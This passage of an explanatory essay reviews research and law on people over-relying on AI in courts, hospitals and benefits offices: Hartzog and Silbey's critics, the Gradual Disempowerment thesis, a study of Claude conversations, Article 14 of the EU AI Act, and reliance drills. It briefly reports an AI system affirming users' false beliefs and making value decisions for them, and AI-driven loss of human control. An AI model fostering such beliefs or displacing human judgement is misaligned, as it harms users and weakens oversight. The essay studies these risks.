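The third step raises a similar problem. Schmitz and Bryson propose a way to keep human responsibility clear when bureaucracies adopt AI. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people under pressure to finish quickly or make money will not stick to such schemes. That may well be true, but it is a prediction that people will use AI badly. Their case that AI is harmful by nature depends on their further claim that it would do serious harm "even in its most optimal deployments", and they give much less support for that claim.

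### How much of this the evidence supports

The Polish colonoscopy study gives some support to the claim about expertise, though the Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pakistan's JudgeGPT trial also gives some support to the claim about decisions, because judges sometimes handed over something close to judging to the AI.

But how much harm the tool does depends a good deal on how people use it. A few evenings of training seem to have changed what judges in Pakistan ask of a chatbot. If so, the chatbot's design determines less than Hartzog and Silbey suggest.

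Of the paper's three charges, the one about relationships has the least evidence, at least inside organisations. But the legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the paper for the online law journal Jotwell, calls it "probably the most indisputable" of the three. It is plausible, but the trials in courts, hospitals and government offices described so far didn't measure whether colleagues talked to each other less. A hospital could find out fairly easily by counting how often trainees consult a senior doctor before and after it introduces a chatbot.

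The step from erosion to destruction is conjecture. Hartzog and Silbey write that using AI within an institution "immediately gives that institution a half-life". Taken literally, this means a loss that never stops. If a court's capacity to judge halved every ten years, an eighth of it would be left after 30. A court that lost a tenth of its capacity in the first year and then held steady would still have nine tenths after 30 years. Most of the studies so far lasted weeks or months, which is too short to distinguish a continuing loss from one that levels off. The three-year colonoscopy study, which found no decline in detection without AI, fits the second pattern better, but it covered one skill in one branch of medicine.

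### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, thinks Hartzog and Silbey's paper measures AI against institutions that don't exist. In the abstract of his January 2026 reply, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what institutions that use AI are being "compared to". The paper describes courts that hold power to account and universities devoted to free inquiry. Perlman calls these noble aspirations and says the institutions don't work that way in practice.

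Whether AI is compared with a competent professional or with the help people have now matters most for those who now get no help. For example, a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer might ask a chatbot for advice. It tells her, correctly, that her landlord gave too little notice, but it also cites a case that doesn't exist. A competent lawyer would have served her much better, but she had no way to get one, and the chatbot's advice about the notice may help her keep her home.

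Perlman's point is strong in Pakistan's courts and Kenya's clinics, where the alternative to a professional with AI is often a very long wait or a hurried consultation. It is weaker when applied to an institution as a whole. One tenant's gain doesn't show what happens to a court when every litigant can file 40 polished pages, and American judges already complain about such filings. AI can also be more dangerous in an institution that is already struggling. An understaffed benefits office would gain the most from a tool that drafts decisions, but its officials have the least time to check the drafts.

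Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time" and don't claim that removing AI would repair them. Perlman wants them to also work out when AI would reduce the existing problems.

Perlman's reply is a small test case. He disclosed that he had conceived nearly all of its points but Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text". If that is right, he did the reasoning himself and delegated much of the wording, though readers have to take his word for it.

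Horwitz finds the question of comparison "somewhat beside the point", since the paper is about what holds an institution together, not how much it produces. He questions instead whether AI started the decline, and suggests it may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". He gives the example of the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters protested against the opinion editor, James Bennet, who then lost his job. Horwitz thinks a healthy newspaper would have told them that the opinion pages were none of their business. To him, this shows that staff had stopped accepting their institution's roles and rules before they had chatbots. The example is open to dispute, because the reporters could answer that they were defending the newspaper's standards.

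If he is right, a fall in public trust over the next decade would not by itself show that AI had caused it. His view also suggests that AI would do more damage in organisations whose norms are already weak. Researchers could test this by giving the same drafting tool to courts where judges regularly discuss cases with colleagues and to courts where they don't, then comparing how often obvious errors get through.

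Horwitz also sees two attitudes to risk in the dispute. Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution, because an institution, once lost, may be impossible to rebuild. That is a serious concern where a whole profession could stop learning a skill, since nobody would be left to teach it, but a poor reason to hold back a tool that a hospital could withdraw next month. Precaution can also do irreversible harm, since a prisoner who waits three years for a trial doesn't get those years back.

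### Institutions that no longer need people

AI might also harm people without anyone using it badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large social systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. The paper builds on the work of the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this kind of dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens.

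They expect AI to weaken the second reason first, which is that institutions need people. As machines do more of the work, a state can draw its revenue from taxes on AI profits and needs its citizens less. Companies and governments that insist on keeping people involved lose out to competitors that don't. Firms that profit from the change can spend some of the money influencing laws and public opinion, which weakens people's deliberate control over institutions as well. In the end people might be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone.

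A government that wanted to cut off benefits to its critics illegally would today need thousands of officials to stop the payments, and some of them would refuse, resign or ring a journalist. If AI agents handled the claims, it might need only a few loyal technicians. Resistance from officials was never a reliable protection, however. The Robodebt scheme ran for years although some officials had known from the start that it might be unlawful.

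Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their influence shrinks, so growth figures and living standards would not reveal the loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

AI could do harm even when no organisation uses it badly. A ministry that replaces half its staff with a cheaper and more accurate system may have made no mistake by its own standards. The harm would come from many organisations making the same sensible choice, and neither better training nor AI that does exactly what its designers intend would prevent it.

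The claim that states have treated people better when they needed them is fairly well grounded in history, but the rest of the argument is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour's share of American national income has stayed around 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation. They think AI will be different because it can compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Governments funded mostly by oil revenue offer a partial test, since they too need less from taxpayers, but they still need people as soldiers and officials.

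The argument also fits some institutions better than others. Kulveit and colleagues analyse the economy, culture and the state, and mention only in passing that something similar might apply to law. A court hears a tenant because the law requires it to, and because a state whose courts ignored people would find it harder to get them to obey, not because it needs her labour. AI weakens the second reason only if the state also stops needing people's cooperation.

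### Would people let it happen?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out the people who would fight it. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, such as AI profits buying political influence. They say little about feedback in the other direction, such as job losses leading to strikes, and strikes to new laws. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

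He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over both the technology and what people say about it. Early decisions can fix a country's course for a long time, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge to use. People react to expectations as well as events. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a comparable rupture, in which the expectation of extremely powerful AI upends a society before the technology arrives.

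These are good reasons to doubt any single predicted path, but they don't show that the other paths are safe. Jedlička himself expects serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that coordination would be hard because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

Timing matters because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood writers could hold up a production in 2023, but the McClatchy reporters who withdrew their bylines this year couldn't stop the company from publishing AI versions of their articles. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where AI is heading, resistance will work best early, when most people still see little reason to resist.

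### What people hand over in real conversations

Most of this debate is about the future, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people already delegate to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

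The researchers looked for three things that could leave a person less in charge of her own life. The AI might encourage false beliefs, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her. She might let it make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or she might let it act for her in matters that involve her values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

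| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% | 1 in 12 |
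| The same, in conversations about software | below 1% | fewer than 1 in 100 |

Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer than severe risk of false beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. The grading was also fairly rough. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but a model that graded every severe case as moderate could also meet that standard.

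The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, and a shift towards personal topics explained only part of the rise. The kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, so this doesn't show that Claude got worse.

Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They were less pleased when there were signs, often their own statements of regret, that they had acted against their values. So an office that chooses the AI tool its staff like best may end up with the one that makes the most decisions for them.

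These results fit poorly with the claim that AI erodes judgement whenever people use it, because most conversations showed no sign of this. But they don't show that AI is harmless to institutions. The study covered consumer accounts, and Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. A radiologist who could no longer read a scan without AI might have lost such a skill, but researchers would be unlikely to detect the loss by examining conversations one at a time.

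Sharma and colleagues also suggest, though their data don't test it, how small individual losses could add up to the larger change that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects the people's values less and less.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, but each could choose their top three concerns from the full list.

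Overreliance ranked eighth among those concerns but only 20th by severity. The study's definition is wider than the one used here and includes emotional dependence on chatbots. The study treats loss of human agency as a separate risk, in which people hand key decisions to AI and may lose the ability to think well for themselves. The experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance.

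The scale may partly explain the low ranking for severity. Its worst grade required more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. It had no category for lost skill or judgement, and if members of a profession lost their skills over 20 years, the effect would barely register by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a cyberattack reaching these thresholds than a gradual social change.

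Even if companies and governments took sensible, affordable precautions, the experts still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks. Only five risks stayed above 10%. Overreliance and loss of agency were not among them, so the average estimate for each of these two lies between 5% and 10%. These are opinions, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than most. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do.

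The panel's experts expected precautions to make all 24 risks less severe, so their answers are closer to Perlman's view than to Hartzog and Silbey's view that the harm is built in. For most of the risks, they gave the main responsibility to governments and the companies that develop general-purpose AI, rather than to the judge or nurse using it, and judged users and the public to be the most exposed.

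## Do laws that require human oversight protect human judgement?

Governments have mostly responded to the risk of overreliance by requiring a person to oversee the AI. The best-known such rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, called automation bias in the article. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will assume a warning in the manual fulfils the duty. They think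 it doesn't, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, although deployers control some of its possible causes, such as how many cases an official handles in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes.

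Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match could do great harm.

### Which uses count, and from when

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

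The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out these areas, which include public benefits, policing and the administration of justice, but not journalism. The examples for courts and benefits offices below come from the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services*.

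| Organisation | High-risk | Not high-risk | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Drafting a judgment's reasons; choosing precedents to fit the facts | Transcribing hearings; polishing a judge's own draft | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital | Medical devices that need outside assessment | Finding people who may need preventive care, if this doesn't affect their access to it | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital emergency department | Ranking patients by urgency without a clinical assessment | – | 2 December 2027 |
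| Benefits office | Recommending whether to grant a benefit; flagging claims for possible fraud | Summarising medical reports that an official must review | 2 December 2027 |
| Newsroom | No listed area for journalism | Ordinary reporting and editing | – |

The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely, and the supplier could keep selling it. The Commission can also limit how parts of the Act, including Article 14, apply to medical devices and some other products where product law already protects people equally well.

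Which tools count as high-risk may matter more than the dates. The Commission exempts the tool that summarises medical reports partly because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. But automation bias makes that review less likely, and an official with 40 claims a day may read only the summary and miss what it left out.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines say that human involvement doesn't change a system's high-risk status. But several of the Commission's exemptions depend on a person checking the output. Laux and Ruschemeier had already criticised this part of the Act because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify and no regulator checks their decision beforehand. Regulators can ask for the provider's written assessment afterwards.

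In courts, too, high-risk uses of AI are hard to separate from other uses. The judge in Esquel could have asked the same assistant to write the reasons for a ruling, which is a high-risk use, or to improve their style, which is not.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person consents.

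The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a lender decided whether to grant the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court treated the lender's decision as automated if the score had been decisive, even when someone at the lender had real power to decide differently.

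Chubut's highest court treated the judge's signature as proof that the judge had made the decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a signature carries much less weight. A benefits agency could train its officials, warn them about automation bias and meet every duty in the AI Act, yet still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if its officials simply follow the tool.

It remains unclear how much human involvement is enough. If officials follow a tool's recommendations in 97% of cases, they may be relying on it instead of their own judgement, or the recommendations may usually be right. The law may also change. A separate EU law that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

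### How could a regulator prove automation bias?

Suppose an official wrongly refuses a claim after an AI tool recommended refusal, and a regulator suspects that the tool's provider never made the official properly aware of automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to prove, so Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating the bias itself as evidence that the provider, or perhaps the agency, failed in its duty. But one wrong refusal hardly proves bias, because the official might have misread the file and refused the claim even without the AI.

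The regulator would need many decisions to find a pattern. It could recreate her work as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much and take too long. A standard psychological test might one day be cheaper, but psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test for unconscious bias, predicts what people do.

They conclude that the most practical evidence is an expert's review of the records, including when the official made each decision. Suppose the records show that she confirmed 60 refusals in an hour, each with a 30-page file. She can't have read the files. She may have trusted the tool too much, or distrusted it but had no time to check. In the second case, more awareness of automation bias wouldn't help her, and the regulator should ask her manager about the workload.

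A regulator also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI tool that picks job candidates for interview. Its provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. If the overseer accepts this, she may be deferring to the tool, or she may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate shows very little. The provider's threshold doesn't bind her, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

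The problem is worse in court cases because only another legal procedure can establish whether a judgment was right. A regulator could show that a judge had accepted an invented precedent, but could not show that an AI had led her to the wrong verdict in a case with no agreed answer.

The law also gives providers a reason to encourage the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Article 14 warns against following AI too readily but doesn't mention this risk. A provider could protect itself by having its system constantly express doubt, and the patient or claimant would suffer if an overseer then rejected a correct result. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge. Such error could do serious harm in clinics like those in the Kenyan trial, where staff often ignored good advice.

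### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules have a deeper flaw. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all depend on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which research shows people do badly.

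In his view, such rules can do harm as well as fail. They make flawed systems look acceptable because a person is supposed to be checking them, and they shift the blame from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it. An official with 12 minutes for each case may have no real chance of finding an error, but she can be blamed for it because she approved the decision.

Some evidence suggests that oversight reassures people more than it should. In the experiments described earlier, even a cursory human review made algorithms' decisions seem fairer. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

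Green's claim about what people can do seems too strong as a general rule. Call workers at the American child welfare agency overrode most of the faulty risk scores, and West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice they could check against a picture. Both groups had information besides the AI's answer. The Dutch officials who received flagged files without explanation had much less. So oversight rules might work better if they required organisations to give overseers independent information and time to use it.

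Besides catching errors, an official can listen to a claimant explain why a record is wrong, and can tell a superior that the same mistake keeps appearing. Robodebt became much more harmful after the department stopped having officers investigate each mismatch. Abolishing the requirement for human oversight could leave citizens worse off unless something better replaced it.

Green proposes a replacement. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. If tests showed that officials missed most of the algorithm's errors, the agency could no longer cite their oversight as a reason to trust the algorithm.

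Robodebt would probably have struggled to pass such a review, because its harms were easy to predict from the averaging formula. But the officials who misled the department and the Ombudsman might have misled a public review too. The evidence could also go out of date whenever the supplier updated its model. A full review seems justified for a system that decides hundreds of thousands of claims, but excessive for a tool that helps one office word its letters.

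### What could regulators measure?

Green's proposal requires a way to tell whether oversight works, which the law doesn't yet provide. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that the dozens of governance instruments in use rarely measure real-world effectiveness. The AI Act has this weakness too, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight without saying what share of errors an overseer should catch. The July amendments also weakened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

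A European standard may fill part of this gap. In August, the German standards body DIN published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), that includes a section called "Testing for automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubted that standards bodies would want to require it for every high-risk system. Regulators could use three measures, though each can mislead.

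The **override rate** is the share of cases in which the overseer changes the AI's output, whether or not the change is correct. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If one official corrects those 50 and another instead changes 50 right answers to wrong ones, both have an override rate of 5%, but the first ends up with no mistakes and the second with 100. A falling rate may mean that officials have stopped checking or that the tool has improved. If a regulator set a minimum rate, officials could meet it by making changes that don't matter.

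**Time per case.** A very short time can show that an official didn't read the file, but a long time doesn't show that she did, since she may have left it open while she answered the phone. Officials could easily meet a minimum time by waiting, and the rule would slow down simple cases that an experienced official can safely decide in a minute.

**Detection of planted errors** is the most direct measure, because the tester knows the right answer. But the result depends on which errors are planted. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures caught most simple slips but missed most errors they could spot only by knowing the reporting rules, so an agency could improve its score by planting more simple slips. Small tests are also imprecise. If officials catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows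 to about 74% to 85%.

A tester should also include correct output, or an official who rejects everything will get a perfect score. A low score doesn't prove automation bias, because the official may not know the rules well enough. To separate the two, a regulator could tell half the officials that an AI had produced the work and the other half that a colleague had, as researchers did with the Greek teachers. If officials missed more errors when they believed the work came from an AI, that would be evidence of bias. If they missed the same number in both cases, they would probably need training in the rules, or more time, rather than a warning about AI.

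The three measures could expose an agency whose officials almost never notice when the tool is wrong, though none of them shows whether a judge weighed an argument fairly or a minister received wise advice. Organisations can also run their own reliance drills with planted errors, without waiting for a regulator.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

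Burnham warned in particular about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different danger from an official who approves whatever a tool recommends. A shared principle could help with both, but if it only required a human to be in control, a government could claim to comply by pointing to the official's signature. The independent checks might protect the official's judgement better if they tested whether overseers can recognise and correct a system's mistakes. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so any British legal duty to carry out such checks may have to wait.

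## What can an organisation do to keep its people able to judge?

An organisation can protect its staff's judgement without waiting for a law, but few large companies publicly acknowledge the need. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, six acknowledged overreliance and only four acknowledged loss of human agency. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 0.4% acknowledged loss of human agency, though the share could be as high as 3%.

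Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported doing something about AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to show which risks they meant. A company may also test its staff's judgement without reporting it, so the lack of a report doesn't prove that no testing takes place. The study covered only listed companies, so it provides little evidence about courts or ministries.

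### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A judge could write down who she thinks should win, and why, before she opens an AI draft. If the draft changes her mind, she will know that it did and can ask what persuaded her. Researchers call a design that makes people stop and think like this a cognitive forcing function.

Much of the research on using such designs with AI goes back to an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once, while others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

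When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to pause or act before seeing it. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so making people pause or act first recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, doing so made no clear difference. The three ways of making people pause or act worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting 30 seconds.

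Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An office that lets its staff choose between designs may therefore end up with one that protects them poorly.

Later results are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions. But no group clearly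 did better than people who were asked no questions, and one analysis found that looking for assumptions made people's verdicts less accurate. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted faulty drafts most often.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on how AI recommendations bias judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias, and they worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. Similar methods had mixed results in medicine before AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had learned about common thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, but training in forcing strategies didn't help medical students.

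Time may partly explain the mixed results. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a polluter's offer to deal with contaminated water in return for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. People who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better-argued essays than people who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but tended to do worse when they had 30. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

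This suggests that a benefits officer with 12 minutes per claim might make worse decisions if her manager told her to think first but gave her no extra time. Even with enough time, thinking first can lead to worse decisions when the AI is good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who wrote their own analysis before seeing GPT-4's scored about nine percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. Seeing the AI's analysis still helped the doctors who wrote first, since their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

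People should therefore write down their own view less to improve today's decisions than to stay in practice and leave a record. The organisation should store that record where the AI can't read it, because GPT-4 often repeated the doctors' diagnoses when it could see them. It could also ask for a written view in only a random sample of cases. An officer who handles 40 claims a day and spends two minutes on each note would spend 80 minutes a day writing notes, but only eight if she wrote them for one claim in ten. The sample would still show how often her initial view differed from the tool's answer.

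### Giving people reasons to doubt, and work of their own

A tool can also warn its users when to doubt its output. Buijsman and colleagues suggest a warning when a case looks unlike those the tool was trained on, since AI is usually less reliable there. The tool could also flag facts that its calculation ignores. NarxCare, for example, could show that a vet had prescribed some of the painkillers on a patient's record. Buijsman and colleagues call such reasons for doubt "defeaters", and acknowledge that evidence for them is still lacking.

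Staff will probably ignore warnings that are usually wrong or slow to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A tool that summarises case files could link each statement to the page it came from. This would make false statements easier to catch but wouldn't reveal what the summary left out.

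Buijsman and colleagues would also rather give people and AI separate jobs than have people correct the AI's work. In a Swedish breast-screening study they describe, one radiologist and an AI examined the same mammograms independently, and women went for further tests if either found something suspicious. The pair found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, with less work. The radiologist still read every scan unaided, so she had little reason to lose her skill. By contrast, a 2023 study found that consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report.

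This separation is harder to arrange when a person and an AI work on the same text. A newspaper could ask a reporter to write her angle in one sentence before she opens a writing assistant, so that she would notice if the finished article argued something else. Buijsman and colleagues call this kind of deliberate obstacle "positive friction". They hope it will help people notice when AI is changing their values, but say it needs more testing.

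### A worked reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing staff with planted AI errors, much as many companies already test them with fake scam emails. The paper counts someone as overreliant only if she follows the AI on a problem she would have solved better alone. A drill should therefore use errors that staff would avoid when working unaided. Otherwise it will mostly measure gaps in their knowledge rather than overreliance.

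In one example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send it, the system stops the email and tells her about the error. She can pause these drills when a patient needs an urgent answer. At that rate, a doctor who answers 40 emails a day would see about nine planted errors a year, too few to show much about how well she spots them.

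A hospital could learn more, without any risk to patients, by using practice files with planted errors. Suppose 30 doctors each compare 20 AI-written notes with recordings of the consultations. Ten of the notes are correct, seven leave out something important and three contain a false statement. Most of the planted errors are omissions because most errors in real AI-written notes are too, with omissions making up 54% to 86% of errors in the audits reviewed in *One note in three* (2026).

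The results below are invented. The last column shows the range in which the true rate plausibly lies.

| Type of note | Notes checked | Notes flagged as wrong | Share flagged | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted omission | 210 | 96 | 46% | 39–52% |
| Planted false statement | 90 | 75 | 83% | 74–90% |
| All planted errors | 300 | 171 | 57% | 51–62% |
| Correct | 300 | 15 | 5% | 3–8% |

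The hospital would learn that its doctors miss about half of the omissions, and could give them a checklist of what every note must contain. The true ranges would be somewhat wider, because some doctors are more careful than others. The doctors would also know they were being tested, so they might well catch fewer errors on a busy ward. To find out whether the AI was the cause, the hospital could have other doctors write notes from the same recordings without AI and see whether they left out the same things.

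The drill would be a very imprecise measure of any one doctor's skill. If a doctor caught six of the ten errors in her drill, her true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Even if all 30 doctors were equally good, luck would probably leave about two of them with three catches or fewer and about three with eight or more. It would be unfair to rank or punish them on these scores.

Small drills are also poor at detecting a gradual decline. If the doctors were tested again a year later and caught 150 of 300 planted errors, their score would have fallen from 57% to 50%, but chance could easily explain that. To be likely to detect a real fall of that size, the hospital would need about 800 planted errors in each drill.

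At five minutes per note, the original drill would take 50 hours of doctors' time. Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills could make staff anxious, make them reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose of each drill to staff afterwards and starting with a simple warning for people who miss an error. They outlined a trial with about 150 medical students but didn't run it, so they have no evidence yet that drills reduce overreliance.

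### Working without the tool

Šucha points to aviation, which keeps pilots flying by hand so that they can take over when the automation fails. An office could copy this by scheduling regular work without AI. Suppose an officer decides 40 claims a day with a tool and 10 without it. If she worked without it for one day in a 20-day month, she would decide 770 claims instead of 800, a loss of just under 4%.

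Pilots also have simulators, where they can practise an emergency and find out at once whether they handled it well. Radiologists can practise on old mammograms where it is now known whether the woman had cancer. A policy adviser has nothing comparable, so a senior colleague would have to read briefs she wrote without AI and tell her what was missing. Without feedback, she might become more confident but no better.

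It isn't clear how much practice is enough. Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence on whether special training helps people cope with AI that fails without warning. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell even though the doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without the AI tool. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work didn't prevent it.

Trainees need more protection because they have no earlier skill to maintain. A court could have new clerks read whole files and write their first 50 memos unaided, then compare each memo with an AI's version. A study of maths students, cited by Zhi and colleagues, supports this order, finding that a language model's explanations helped most when students had tried the problems themselves first. However, trainees would work more slowly this way, and senior staff would have to correct worse drafts.

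An organisation can't protect every task in this way. Buijsman and colleagues would protect the skills that people still need after AI has taken over routine work. Children learn arithmetic before they use calculators because it gives them a feel for numbers, and programmers who have written code themselves can better judge an AI's code.

### Measuring dependence and drawing a boundary

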